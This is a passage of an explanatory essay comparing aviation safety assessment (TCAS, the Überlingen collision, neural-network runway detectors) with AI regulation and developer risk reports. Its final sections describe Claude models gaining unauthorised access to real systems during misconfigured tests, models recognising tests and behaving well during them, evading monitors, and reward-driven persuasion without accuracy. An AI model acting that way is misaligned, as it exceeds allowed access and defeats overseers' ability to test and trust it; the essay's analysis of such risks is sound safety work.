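A system could achieve an excellent risk ratio by telling pilots to climb or descend whenever another aircraft came anywhere near. Pilots would soon stop obeying it, and controllers would have to deal with aircraft that kept leaving their assigned altitudes. Assessors therefore judge the number and type of alerts separately from safety.

To assess safety, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme, uses encounters in which the aircraft's paths pass within about 500 feet of each other horizontally. It uses a wider range of encounters to assess compatibility with air traffic control and pilots' confidence. EUROCONTROL relied mainly on real encounters recorded by radar. It counted alerts, reversals, complicated sequences of advice and large departures from the assigned altitude, and checked whether pilots had enough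 time between messages.

In Europe, most unwanted alerts occur when pilots are climbing or descending and intend to level off 1,000 feet above or below another aircraft. TCAS II may predict that they will continue through the other aircraft's altitude. The resulting alert is not "false" in the FAA's failure analysis, because the equipment has tracked both aircraft correctly and applied its rules.

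ACAS Xa reduced the total number of resolution advisories by about 60%, but it also gave no corrective advice in 13 of the 86 very close encounters in the radar data, compared with 2 for TCAS II and a limit of 4 in the European criteria. The working groups responsible accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. Their decision is reasonable, since these encounters involved very slow convergence and did not substantially raise the simulated risk. But pilots who watch another aircraft pass nearby without an alert may well trust the system less, and EUROCONTROL wanted their training to prepare them for this.

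These measures are indirect. Counting alerts can show that a system interrupts pilots less often, but not whether they will obey the next alert.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing paths. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb, and the 757's issued a command to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided near Überlingen, about 1,100 feet below their original altitude, and all 71 people on board died.

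At the time of the accident, some of the controller's equipment was out of service for maintenance, but TCAS worked as designed on both aircraft. By the FAA's definitions, no advisory on either aircraft was incorrect, false or missing.

The collision is probably best classed as induced. If the 757 had had no TCAS, it would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,000 feet above the descending Tupolev. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the controller had said nothing. The collision resulted from combining TCAS with the controller's instructions, either of which could have separated the aircraft alone.

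Aviation authorities now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Engineers also changed the reversal logic, which lets TCAS replace a climb with a descent, or a descent with a climb, when the first advice is not working. According to EUROCONTROL, version 7.0 often failed to reverse in time when both aircraft moved in the same vertical direction. Version 7.1 monitors whether aircraft are complying with their advice, so in a repeat of Überlingen it could give the 757's crew a climb advisory once it was clear that the Tupolev was still descending. EUROCONTROL puts the success rate of reversals in such encounters at about 98%.

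Europe treated the flaw in version 7.0 as a hazard with a measurable rate. According to EUROCONTROL, that rate exceeded the tolerable limit for catastrophic events caused by equipment, even though the flaw could cause harm without any component failing.

This flaw has little effect on the overall risk ratio if every simulated pilot obeys. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's tests with both crews responding, the ratio fell only from 1.61% with version 7.0 to 1.59% with version 7.1. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that an earlier European model did not adequately represent encounters like Überlingen, and engineers built a special model for them. In a separate evaluation, Lincoln Laboratory used encounters designed to make TCAS fail. Such stress tests can reveal a problem that an average would hide, though they do not show how common it is. Engineers need both kinds of test when they change the logic, because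 a fix for one type of encounter can make others worse.

### Pilots who do not follow the advice

The standard simulated pilot responds to the first advisory after five seconds with a set acceleration. Real pilots' responses vary much more. The Dutch study cites an analysis of almost 81,000 encounters near 20 large American airports, in which pilots followed only 62% of advisories to climb or descend. In European data, pilots ignored such advisories or did the opposite in 27% of cases. A worldwide survey of pilots, which covered advisories of all kinds, found that a smaller share, about 11%, were not followed. The most common reason pilots gave for disregarding an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft.

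Engineers often allow for this by averaging the result when both crews respond with the result when one does not. With a response rate of 62%, the American figures for version 7.1 give

0.62 × 1.59% + 0.38 × 9.61% = 4.6%,

almost three times the ratio when everyone obeys. The calculation is only illustrative, since the response rate comes from traffic near large airports, and it leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds.

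The Dutch study varied sensor errors and pilots' responses at random within each encounter. The conventional method often gave lower probabilities of a near-collision than this more detailed simulation, and the gap was consistently larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. Whether crews responded mattered far more than which of the two systems they used. This suggests authorities might gain more from persuading pilots to follow the advice than from improving the logic further, although reducing unnecessary alerts could help with both.

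### What the measurement depends on

Collision avoidance is unusually easy to measure because it has one narrow function and a short list of possible outputs. Engineers can keep the logic fixed and vary the traffic, the sensors and the pilots. Even so, EUROCONTROL ran about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviours over three months. A general-purpose AI model has many more possible tasks and outputs.

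The people involved also agree that a near-collision, which is defined in feet, is never desirable. Unwanted alerts are less clear-cut, which is partly why assessing them requires so many separate measures.

The third requirement is a credible model of encounters. EUROCONTROL started with more than 12 million flight hours of radar data, found 22,876 encounters suitable for its safety model, and recombined their features to generate millions more. Operational experts checked that the results were realistic, and two outside organisations tested samples in their own simulators. But the model represents the traffic of 2015 to 2018, and it excludes encounters among three or more aircraft because radar had recorded too few to model reliably. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service to catch risks the simulations had missed.

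Finally, the risk ratio needs a baseline without the system, which is harder to get once most airliners carry it. In some recorded encounters, pilots had climbed or descended in response to TCAS advisories, so EUROCONTROL had to remove the effects of those advisories and reconstruct the original paths. The reconstruction assumes that pilots and controllers would have behaved the same way without TCAS. If they take less care because they expect TCAS to protect them, the baseline includes near-collisions that would not have happened without the system, and the risk ratio overstates its benefit.

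## A neural network that finds the runway

Engineers could calculate ACAS Xa's advice because they had a mathematical model of how aircraft move. Nobody has a comparable model of what runways look like to a camera in every light and from every angle. Developers of camera-based landing aids therefore train a neural network, a mathematical function with up to millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. The trained network will still get some new images wrong, even if every part works and nobody on the project made a mistake.

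Two projects have examined what this means for certification. Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, studied its landing system with EASA in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020) and then with the FAA, which released a report on the work in May 2022, according to AVweb (2022). *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) demonstrates a certification method on a similar system built by Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft.

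### What the network does and what surrounds it

Daedalean's system helps pilots of small aircraft land on hard-surface runways, by day and in good visibility. EASA describes it in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which sets out what the agency expects from applicants. The network takes a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from a camera on the aircraft's nose and outputs the runway's position in the image and its shape, with an estimate of the uncertainty. Conventional software then calculates where the aircraft is relative to the runway, smooths the result over time, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is above, below or to the side of the proper path.

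Other functions monitor the camera, the quality of the images and the system's internal health. If an image is too unlike those used in training, or if the estimated uncertainty is high, the system disables its guidance. The prototype display also shows an enlarged picture of the runway with its corners marked, so the pilot can see whether the marks are in the right place.

Xwing's system has similar layers, and its neural network never moves the controls itself. The software discards detections with a confidence score below 0.7. A health monitor checks whether the runway is the expected one, whether its corners form a plausible shape, and whether the estimated position has jumped. The wider system compares the result with satellite navigation and the radio landing system.

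These checks replace some misleading guidance with no guidance. That is usually better on a clear day, when a blank display is a nuisance but a runway marked in the wrong place could be dangerous. But a monitor that rejects too much makes the aid rarely available, so an applicant needs separate limits for lost guidance and misleading guidance.

### Stating a function that is learned from examples

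In conventional avionics software, engineers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check it. Durand and colleagues explain that this does not work for a neural network, because no engineer chose its parameters to meet a particular requirement and no one can say what a single parameter contributes to the output. The applicant has to state the intended function in other ways.

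For the landing system's operational design domain, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the images. Durand and colleagues also want the expected proportion of each condition. A network's overall error rate depends on how often it operates in conditions it handles badly, whereas a brake designer can say what brakes are for without saying how many landings take place in rain.

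Data requirements partly replace the written requirements used elsewhere, because labelled images define by example what the network should do. In Daedalean's project, people marked the four corners of the runway in every image, and reviewers checked the marks by statistical sampling and against other data sources. If the annotators had consistently taken the wrong painted line for the start of the runway, the network could have learned their mistake and passed every test that used labels made the same way.

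The intended function also determines how to divide the data between training and testing. Daedalean's developers included runways in their test images that were not in the training data, because the system has to work on runways in general. Xwing trained its network on every runway its airline expected to use, at 65 airports and their alternates, and called this "healthy" overfitting. That is reasonable for an aircraft restricted to those airports, but good results there would be little evidence that the network works elsewhere.

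Performance requirements specify how accurate the network must be. For detection, EASA suggests measuring precision, the share of reported runways that are real, and recall, the share of real runways that the network reports. These measures help developers choose between models, but an assessor cannot determine from them alone how often a pilot would receive bad guidance. That also depends on which errors occur together and which ones the surrounding software catches.

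The result is more specific than many conventional statements of function, because it defines a domain with stated ranges that an assessor can test. But the domain includes only the conditions that somebody thought of. If nobody included worn markings or a road running parallel to the runway, the network may handle them badly without violating any written requirement.

### What kind of event is a missed runway?

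Suppose the network detects no runway on a clear afternoon, well inside the stated domain, or places the runway's corners on a taxiway. The FAA's definitions of failure and error fit some explanations of this output better than others.

| Explanation | Closest category | Usual evidence that the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The camera broke | Failure | A failure rate and a fault tree |
| The training data left out wet runways, or the labels were wrong | Error in requirements or development | Development assurance |
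| The data and training were sound, but the network got this image wrong | Limited accuracy | Performance tests |

It is hard to call the miss in the last case a failure, because the network works exactly as it did on the day it was installed and would miss the runway again if given the same image. It is also hard to call the miss an error in the FAA's sense, because it can happen without anyone making a mistake. If the specification allows the network to miss one image in ten, a single miss is within the specification.

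The choice of category determines what evidence the applicant needs. A failure condition must arise from a failure or error, so an applicant could argue that an ordinary inaccuracy is neither and falls outside 25.1309(b). That argument would be weak if the inaccuracy endangered the aircraft, because a design that relies on a more accurate network than the one installed contains a design error.

EASA avoids the problem by having applicants treat wrong outputs as failure modes. It asks them to choose performance measures that conservatively estimate how often each one will occur. Pai (2025) explains the reasoning in more detail in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Pai includes the network's insufficient performance in the fault tree as an event with its own probability, alongside random hardware failures, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice.

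The network is deterministic, so the probability has to come from its inputs. Some images are more common than others, and each is either one that the network gets right or one that it gets wrong. The probability of failure is therefore

P(failure) = the sum, over all possible images, of P(image) × W(image),

where W is 1 if the network's output for that image is wrong and 0 if it is right. The same approach could have given a rate for the fixed threshold in the Warsaw braking logic.

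Including these errors in the fault tree makes sense, since they might be the largest contributor to the failure condition. But the resulting number depends on the conditions in which the network is used, much as a collision avoidance system's risk ratio depends on the traffic. A worn pump can fail on any flight, while a network might fail on nearly every approach to one oddly painted runway and almost never anywhere else, so a low average could hide a high risk to crews based at that airport. EASA recognises that these are average errors, and suggests that applicants find where in the domain errors are concentrated and add protection there.

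### From a safety target to an error rate

Pai analyzes a system that warns crews when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure condition, with a target rate of at most 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides that target among the parts of the system and allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 1 in 5,000 taxi operations (2 × 10⁻⁴).

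The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches the sign. Conventional software confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of them, so the component fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. If each image has the same probability *p* of a miss, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

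where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124, the result is almost exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai adds a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could therefore be good enough for a component that may fail only once in 5,000 operations.

The calculation depends heavily on the images being independent, and Pai concedes that images from one video are not. If glare hides the sign in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next. Pai responds that the formula only sets the requirements, and that the applicant must verify them with realistic, correlated images.

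Suppose that on 1 taxi operation in 1,000, glare hides the sign in all 12 images. The average miss rate can still be 0.1, but the component fails on at least 1 operation in 1,000, five times the allowed rate. In the worst case, misses would always come in groups of seven. Twelve images contain 1.2 misses on average, so the component would fail in 1.2 ÷ 7, or 17%, of encounters, even though the network still met the requirement for single images.

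Pai's defence holds only because the requirements still include the original limit of 1 in 5,000 for the whole component. An applicant who verified the image rate alone would have shown very little about safety. The image rate is still useful to developers as a goal during training, when testing whole taxi operations would be slow.

The example also omits false detections. Pai leaves them for later work and says that this makes the current requirements more optimistic than they should be.

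### How many trials a small probability needs

If each trial has a probability *p* of an error, the probability of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

Thirty thousand clean approaches therefore support a claim of 1 error in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. Xwing's cargo airline, which had 35 small aircraft, made more than 400 flights a week. The last column shows how long collecting the evidence would take at 400 approaches a week.

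| Claimed limit per approach | Error-free approaches needed | Time at 400 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 7.5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 75 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 14 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 144,000 years |

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the airline would need about 47,000 approaches to support 10⁻⁴. If the developers retrained the network to correct that error, they would have a different network, so the earlier approaches would no longer count in full as trials of it.

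Cameras take images quickly, so a large set of test images can come from only a few approaches. Durand and colleagues tested their network on 3,488 real images from nine flights. If the network had made no errors on them, treating every image as independent would give a bound of about 9 × 10⁻⁴ per image. Treating each flight as one trial would give a bound of 28% per flight (from the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for so few trials). The images do contain more information than nine yes-or-no results, because distance and angle change during an approach. But they cover only nine flights' worth of weather, light and runways, which are the conditions most likely to make a whole approach go wrong.

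The same caution applies to Pai's estimate that developers need about 26,400 independent images. With that many, there would be at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured error rate differed from the true one by more than 0.012. At 12 images per sign, 2,200 encounters would supply enough images, but if images of the same sign are nearly copies of one another, developers would need closer to 26,400 encounters. Verifying the component's own limit of 1 in 5,000 would take 15,000 encounters without a failure.

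### When the test data do not match operation

Even many independent trials can mislead if their mix of conditions differs from the mix in service. Suppose a network makes an error on 1 approach in 100,000 in good light, but on 1 in 100 when the sun is low and ahead. If 1% of the test approaches have a low sun, the measured error rate will be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. An airline that often flies west in the evening might meet a low sun on 5% of approaches, and its error rate would be about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. The network would be the same in both cases, and so would the stated domain, unless it specified how often each condition occurs.

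Conditions also change after approval, as airports repaint markings and cameras age. EASA therefore wants applicants to plan how they will collect data in service and check that their assumptions about the domain still hold. For the landing system, that could mean comparing its output with satellite navigation or a radio landing system, where one is available, and recording when they differ.

Simulation can supply conditions that are rare or dangerous in flight. Durand and colleagues used an algorithm that chooses simulated approaches near the boundary between success and failure, then fits a surface that predicts where the network will fail. They varied only distance and glide slope angle and, for illustration, stopped after 33 rounds. They estimated the probability of failure at 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit of 10⁻⁴ they had set.

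This method needs far fewer trials than the 3/n rule because it makes stronger assumptions. The simulated images have to resemble real ones, and the fitted surface has to be right between the tested points. Another problem is that the limit is per approach, while the estimate appears to be the weighted share of positions at which the network fails. An aircraft passes through many positions on each approach, so a small share of bad positions could affect a large share of approaches.

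Durand and colleagues suggest that an applicant in this situation could switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. With the distances they assumed, this would exclude about 18% of the modelled positions. The applicant would be changing the statement of intended function in response to a disappointing result in the failure analysis. This is legitimate if the system really is off beyond two miles and pilots know it. An assessor should then check again under 25.1301 whether the aid is suitable for its purpose, since at 90 knots two miles leaves only 80 seconds of guidance.

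### How architecture lowers the target

No developer could show by testing that a network has an error rate of 10⁻⁹, so applicants design the system to tolerate far more frequent errors from it. The illustrative hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues classifies a wrong aircraft position as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach. It classifies failure to detect the runway as only major, with a limit of 10⁻⁴, because the aircraft has other ways to find its position and other systems check the network's output.

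A rough calculation shows the benefit. Suppose that misleading guidance may occur on no more than 1 in 10 million approaches. If the network misplaces the runway on 1 approach in 10,000, and an independent monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those cases, the combined probability is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

Testing the network against its limit would take 30,000 error-free approaches. Testing the monitor would take 3,000 cases of misplaced runways, all of which it would have to catch, and engineers could create many of those cases artificially. Both tests are feasible, but a test of 30 million approaches is not.

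The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to the network's errors. The network's own confidence score is a poor basis for a monitor, because the network can give a wrong answer a high score. A second network trained on similar images may make the same mistakes, and EASA wants applicants to check that items treated as independent have uncorrelated errors. Satellite navigation is much more independent of the camera. But AVweb reports that the FAA project evaluated Daedalean's system as a backup for aids such as GPS, so satellite navigation might be unavailable when the pilot most needs the system.

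Smoothing over time helps with isolated errors but does little about a mistake that lasts for the whole approach. *CoDANN II*, the second report by EASA and Daedalean, has a section on combining a network with conventional filtering in its safety assessment chapter.

In its 2024 paper, EASA says it will at first accept only applications whose learned components contain nothing at development assurance level A or B. But it also says the landing system could contribute to hazardous failure conditions, which normally call for level B. An applicant would therefore need an architecture in which the network cannot cause such a condition by itself.

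Pilots often provide the other layer, as they do for the No Entry sign, and Daedalean's system operates only when they can see the runway. After MCAS, an assessor should want evidence that pilots would notice misplaced corners, particularly after months in which the corners were always right. EASA does not accept systems that could create over-reliance, which it defines as reliance that leaves the user unable to oversee the system, and it expects tests with users to check for this. EASA says that connecting the system to an autopilot would require considering more severe failure conditions.

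### Where the authorities stand in late 2026

EASA has gone furthest in writing down its expectations, but most of them are not yet binding. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and aims to maintain the current level of safety. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Any changes to the airworthiness rules would therefore be more likely to come from the second proposal.

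On 3 June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. The draft also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The comment period closed on 12 August. In a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the November proposal and the June draft among its recent work, but not the second proposal.

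The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap describes the FAA's planned work but does not explain how applicants can show compliance.

Both authorities are relying on an industry standard that EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE are jointly developing as ED-324 and ARP6983. It is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. Pai, whose work has informed the committees, wrote in July 2025 that the standard was still unpublished. EASA plans to draw on the standard to complete its own guidance.

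The division between function and failure remains. In its 2024 paper, EASA considers rules 25.1301, 25.1302 and 25.1309 still valid for AI-based systems, provided that new standards and means of compliance fill the gaps. The September 2026 paper suggests separate questions for authorities to ask about intended function and safety impact. One question about intended function is what the system should *not* be used for, which the older guidance covers less directly.

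The evidence does change for a learned component. Conventional software has no failure rate, but EASA wants the same performance tests to show that a learned component does its job and to supply a probability for the failure analysis. The two assessments then also share their main weakness. If the stated domain omits a common condition, the component will look both more suitable and less likely to fail than it is. EASA acknowledges in its paper that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more investigation.

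## Capability and malfunction in AI rules and risk reports

A runway detector has one stated job, so an assessor can ask whether it suits that job and how often it fails. Regulators and developers who assess general-purpose models rarely have a stated job to start from. They mostly sort risks by what a model can do, what it tends to do, and who might misuse it.

### Purpose and capability in the EU AI Act

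The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act bases the duties for AI *systems* on their use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. For general-purpose *models*, the strictest duties depend on capability.

The Act's rules for AI systems rely on *intended purpose*. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This is close to intended function in 25.1301, which also depends on what the applicant says the equipment is for. Because the Act counts advertising as part of the description, a company cannot describe its product narrowly in the manual and broadly in its advertisements. But the description may be scattered across many documents, as JATR found with MCAS.

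The Act also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, defined in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Suppose a company sells software for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs, and a hospital uses it to rank surgeons. The company did not intend that use but could easily have foreseen it. The nearest aircraft rule is 25.1302(d), on crew errors, but that rule has a good-faith condition and the Act's definition does not.

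The purpose of a general-purpose assistant is hard to define, because users can change it by typing a different request. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. That company might then take on the duties of a high-risk provider without realising it.

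The Act therefore uses *systemic risk*, rather than purpose, to pick out the most worrying general-purpose models. This is risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that could have large effects on the EU market, public safety or society. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

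That number is a rough stand-in for capability. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these risks assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability itself.

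If capability is defined relative to the best models, a model could drop out of the class when better models appear, even though it could still do as much harm as before. Under 25.1309, by contrast, a catastrophic failure is classed as catastrophic regardless of how other aircraft perform. The relative definition makes some sense for misuse, because restricting one model achieves little if criminals can easily get a better one. It makes less sense for malfunctions, because the existence of a newer model doesn't protect a hospital that relies on an older one.

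As of late 2026, the Commission can act on a dangerous capability in a general-purpose model, but the Act's duties for a CV screener have not yet begun. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that the EU has postponed the requirements for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, until 2 December 2027.

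### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet the Act's duties. Like an FAA advisory circular, it describes one way to comply, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Its safety and security chapter lists three main sources of systemic risk:

- **Capabilities** are what a model can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks, planning over long periods or evading human oversight. A model that can break into a bank's network has this capability even if it refuses every request to do so.
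- **Propensities** are what a model tends to do. The list includes making things up, unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and resisting changes to its goals. A model that invents a court case in 1 legal answer out of 50 has a measurable propensity to do so.
- **Affordances** are what its deployment lets it do. They include access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users. The same model can do more damage if it can run programs on the bank's computers than if it can only answer questions in a chat window.

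Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which its Claude models accidentally gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude had the capability to break in, and the mistaken connection was the affordance. Whether Claude also showed a bad propensity depends on how clear it was that the targets were real.

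In the FAA's terms, the misconfiguration was a human error. Like MCAS, Claude acted on false information. MCAS's authority over the stabiliser was also an affordance in the Code's sense. The aircraft rules have no separate heading for such authority, although it largely determines how much harm a false input can do.

The Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
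- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they test the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, work out how harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. An estimate can be as simple as "moderate". The Act also defines risk by probability and severity, according to the glossary of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Failure analysis under 25.1309(b) uses both too, but there the FAA sets the targets. Under the Code, the developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them and decides whether the model meets them.

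Developers usually express these criteria as tiers, which they must define by capability and may also define by propensity. Relying on capability alone is sensible for misuse, because a determined user may get around a model's tendency to refuse. It is much less informative for malfunctions, because two equally capable models could be in the same tier even if one made dangerous mistakes ten times as often.

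One of the Code's requirements is close to good failure analysis. Developers must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This resembles the FAA's rule on hidden failures, but the Code doesn't limit how likely the remaining failures may be.

Developers must also report how they intend the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to help with. This describes how the model should behave more than what it is for. An assessor could use it to check whether the model refuses requests for help with weapons, but not whether the model is suitable for advising nurses on drug doses. The Code separately requires the expected uses and the assumptions behind them, and these are closer to what EASA wants from a statement of intended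 function.

### Where loss of control belongs

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, separate misuse from malfunction more explicitly than the Code does. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which uses three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People deliberately use AI to cause harm | Voice cloning for fraud |
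| Malfunctions | AI fails, or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways | Wrong medical advice |
| Systemic risks | Harm follows from widespread use across society | Fewer jobs for new workers |

"Systemic" therefore means something different here than in the AI Act, where misuse can also be a systemic risk. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the same categories. Bengio and colleagues say the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

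They define reliability as how far a system functions as intended "by the developer or user". This definition is ambiguous when the two want different things. If someone tricks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the model has done what the user intended but not what the developer intended. Whether that counts as a malfunction depends on whose intention the assessor uses. The question seldom arises in aviation, because the rules assume that pilots and manufacturers both want a safe flight.

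Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction. They argue that it would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. The usual worry about propensity is *misalignment*, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers, users or society.

In *goal misspecification*, developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Goal misspecification closely resembles an error in requirements.

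In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model learns an unintended goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The researchers had set the right goal, but the training examples fitted both collecting the coin and going to that location. An assessor could call that an error in the training data, much like leaving wet runways out of the runway detector's images.

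Neither case is a failure in the FAA's sense, though "malfunction" is a fair description in everyday language. A misaligned model may never have functioned as intended, and nothing in it has to have worn out or broken.

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control. This form of loss of control is an exception to the category. It is malicious use, because the system would be doing what it was told.

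Loss of control is the clearest case in which capability and malfunction must be assessed together. A misaligned model that can barely finish a simple task causes mostly minor problems, and a very capable model that reliably does what its developers intend would not escape their control by itself.

### Capability thresholds and misalignment assessments

Developers first focused on what models can do and how people might misuse them. Anthropic's scaling policy uses *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or do more analysis. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) said that the policy had so far mainly addressed serious misuse by people. The policy also contained commitments on harm arising from a model's own behaviour, but these would apply only to future models that passed a capability threshold.

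Capability thresholds, like severity classes in aviation, determine how much evidence a developer needs based on how bad the consequences could be. But severity classes start from stated functions, while a threshold depends on what a model could do at its most capable, whether or not anyone wants that ability.

Misalignment now has its own assessment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three threats in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". In early 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, ran a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and described it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

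Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on misalignment from eight claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities".
- Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that nobody knows about is very unlikely.
- Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment.

The structure is like an AND gate in a fault tree, because a catastrophe would require several protections to fail together. The second claim also combines four arguments. Individually, they support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic takes them together to support "very unlikely". That step is valid only if the arguments are reasonably independent. A model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could undermine several arguments at once, just as a burst tyre could cut both brake lines. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic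 lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

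### Why the argument from limited capability weakens

A simplified calculation shows how much can depend on capability. For a catastrophe caused by misalignment,

P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(misaligned, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if both).

Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 1%, 10% and 20%. Their product is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If a later model is certain to be capable enough and the other two probabilities stay the same, the product rises to 2%, a hundred times higher, even if the developer has made no mistake and weakened no safeguard.

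The other two probabilities may also change, because a more capable model may be better at hiding misalignment and evading monitors. If safeguards then failed half the time, the risk would rise to 5%. Capability would act as a common cause, weakening protections that the first calculation treated as fixed.

Capability has been growing quickly. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, reported that models succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 2.5 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a newer set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year. Task length doesn't measure the ability to cause a catastrophe, but a risk assessment that depends on models being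 unable to work alone for long could go out of date within months.

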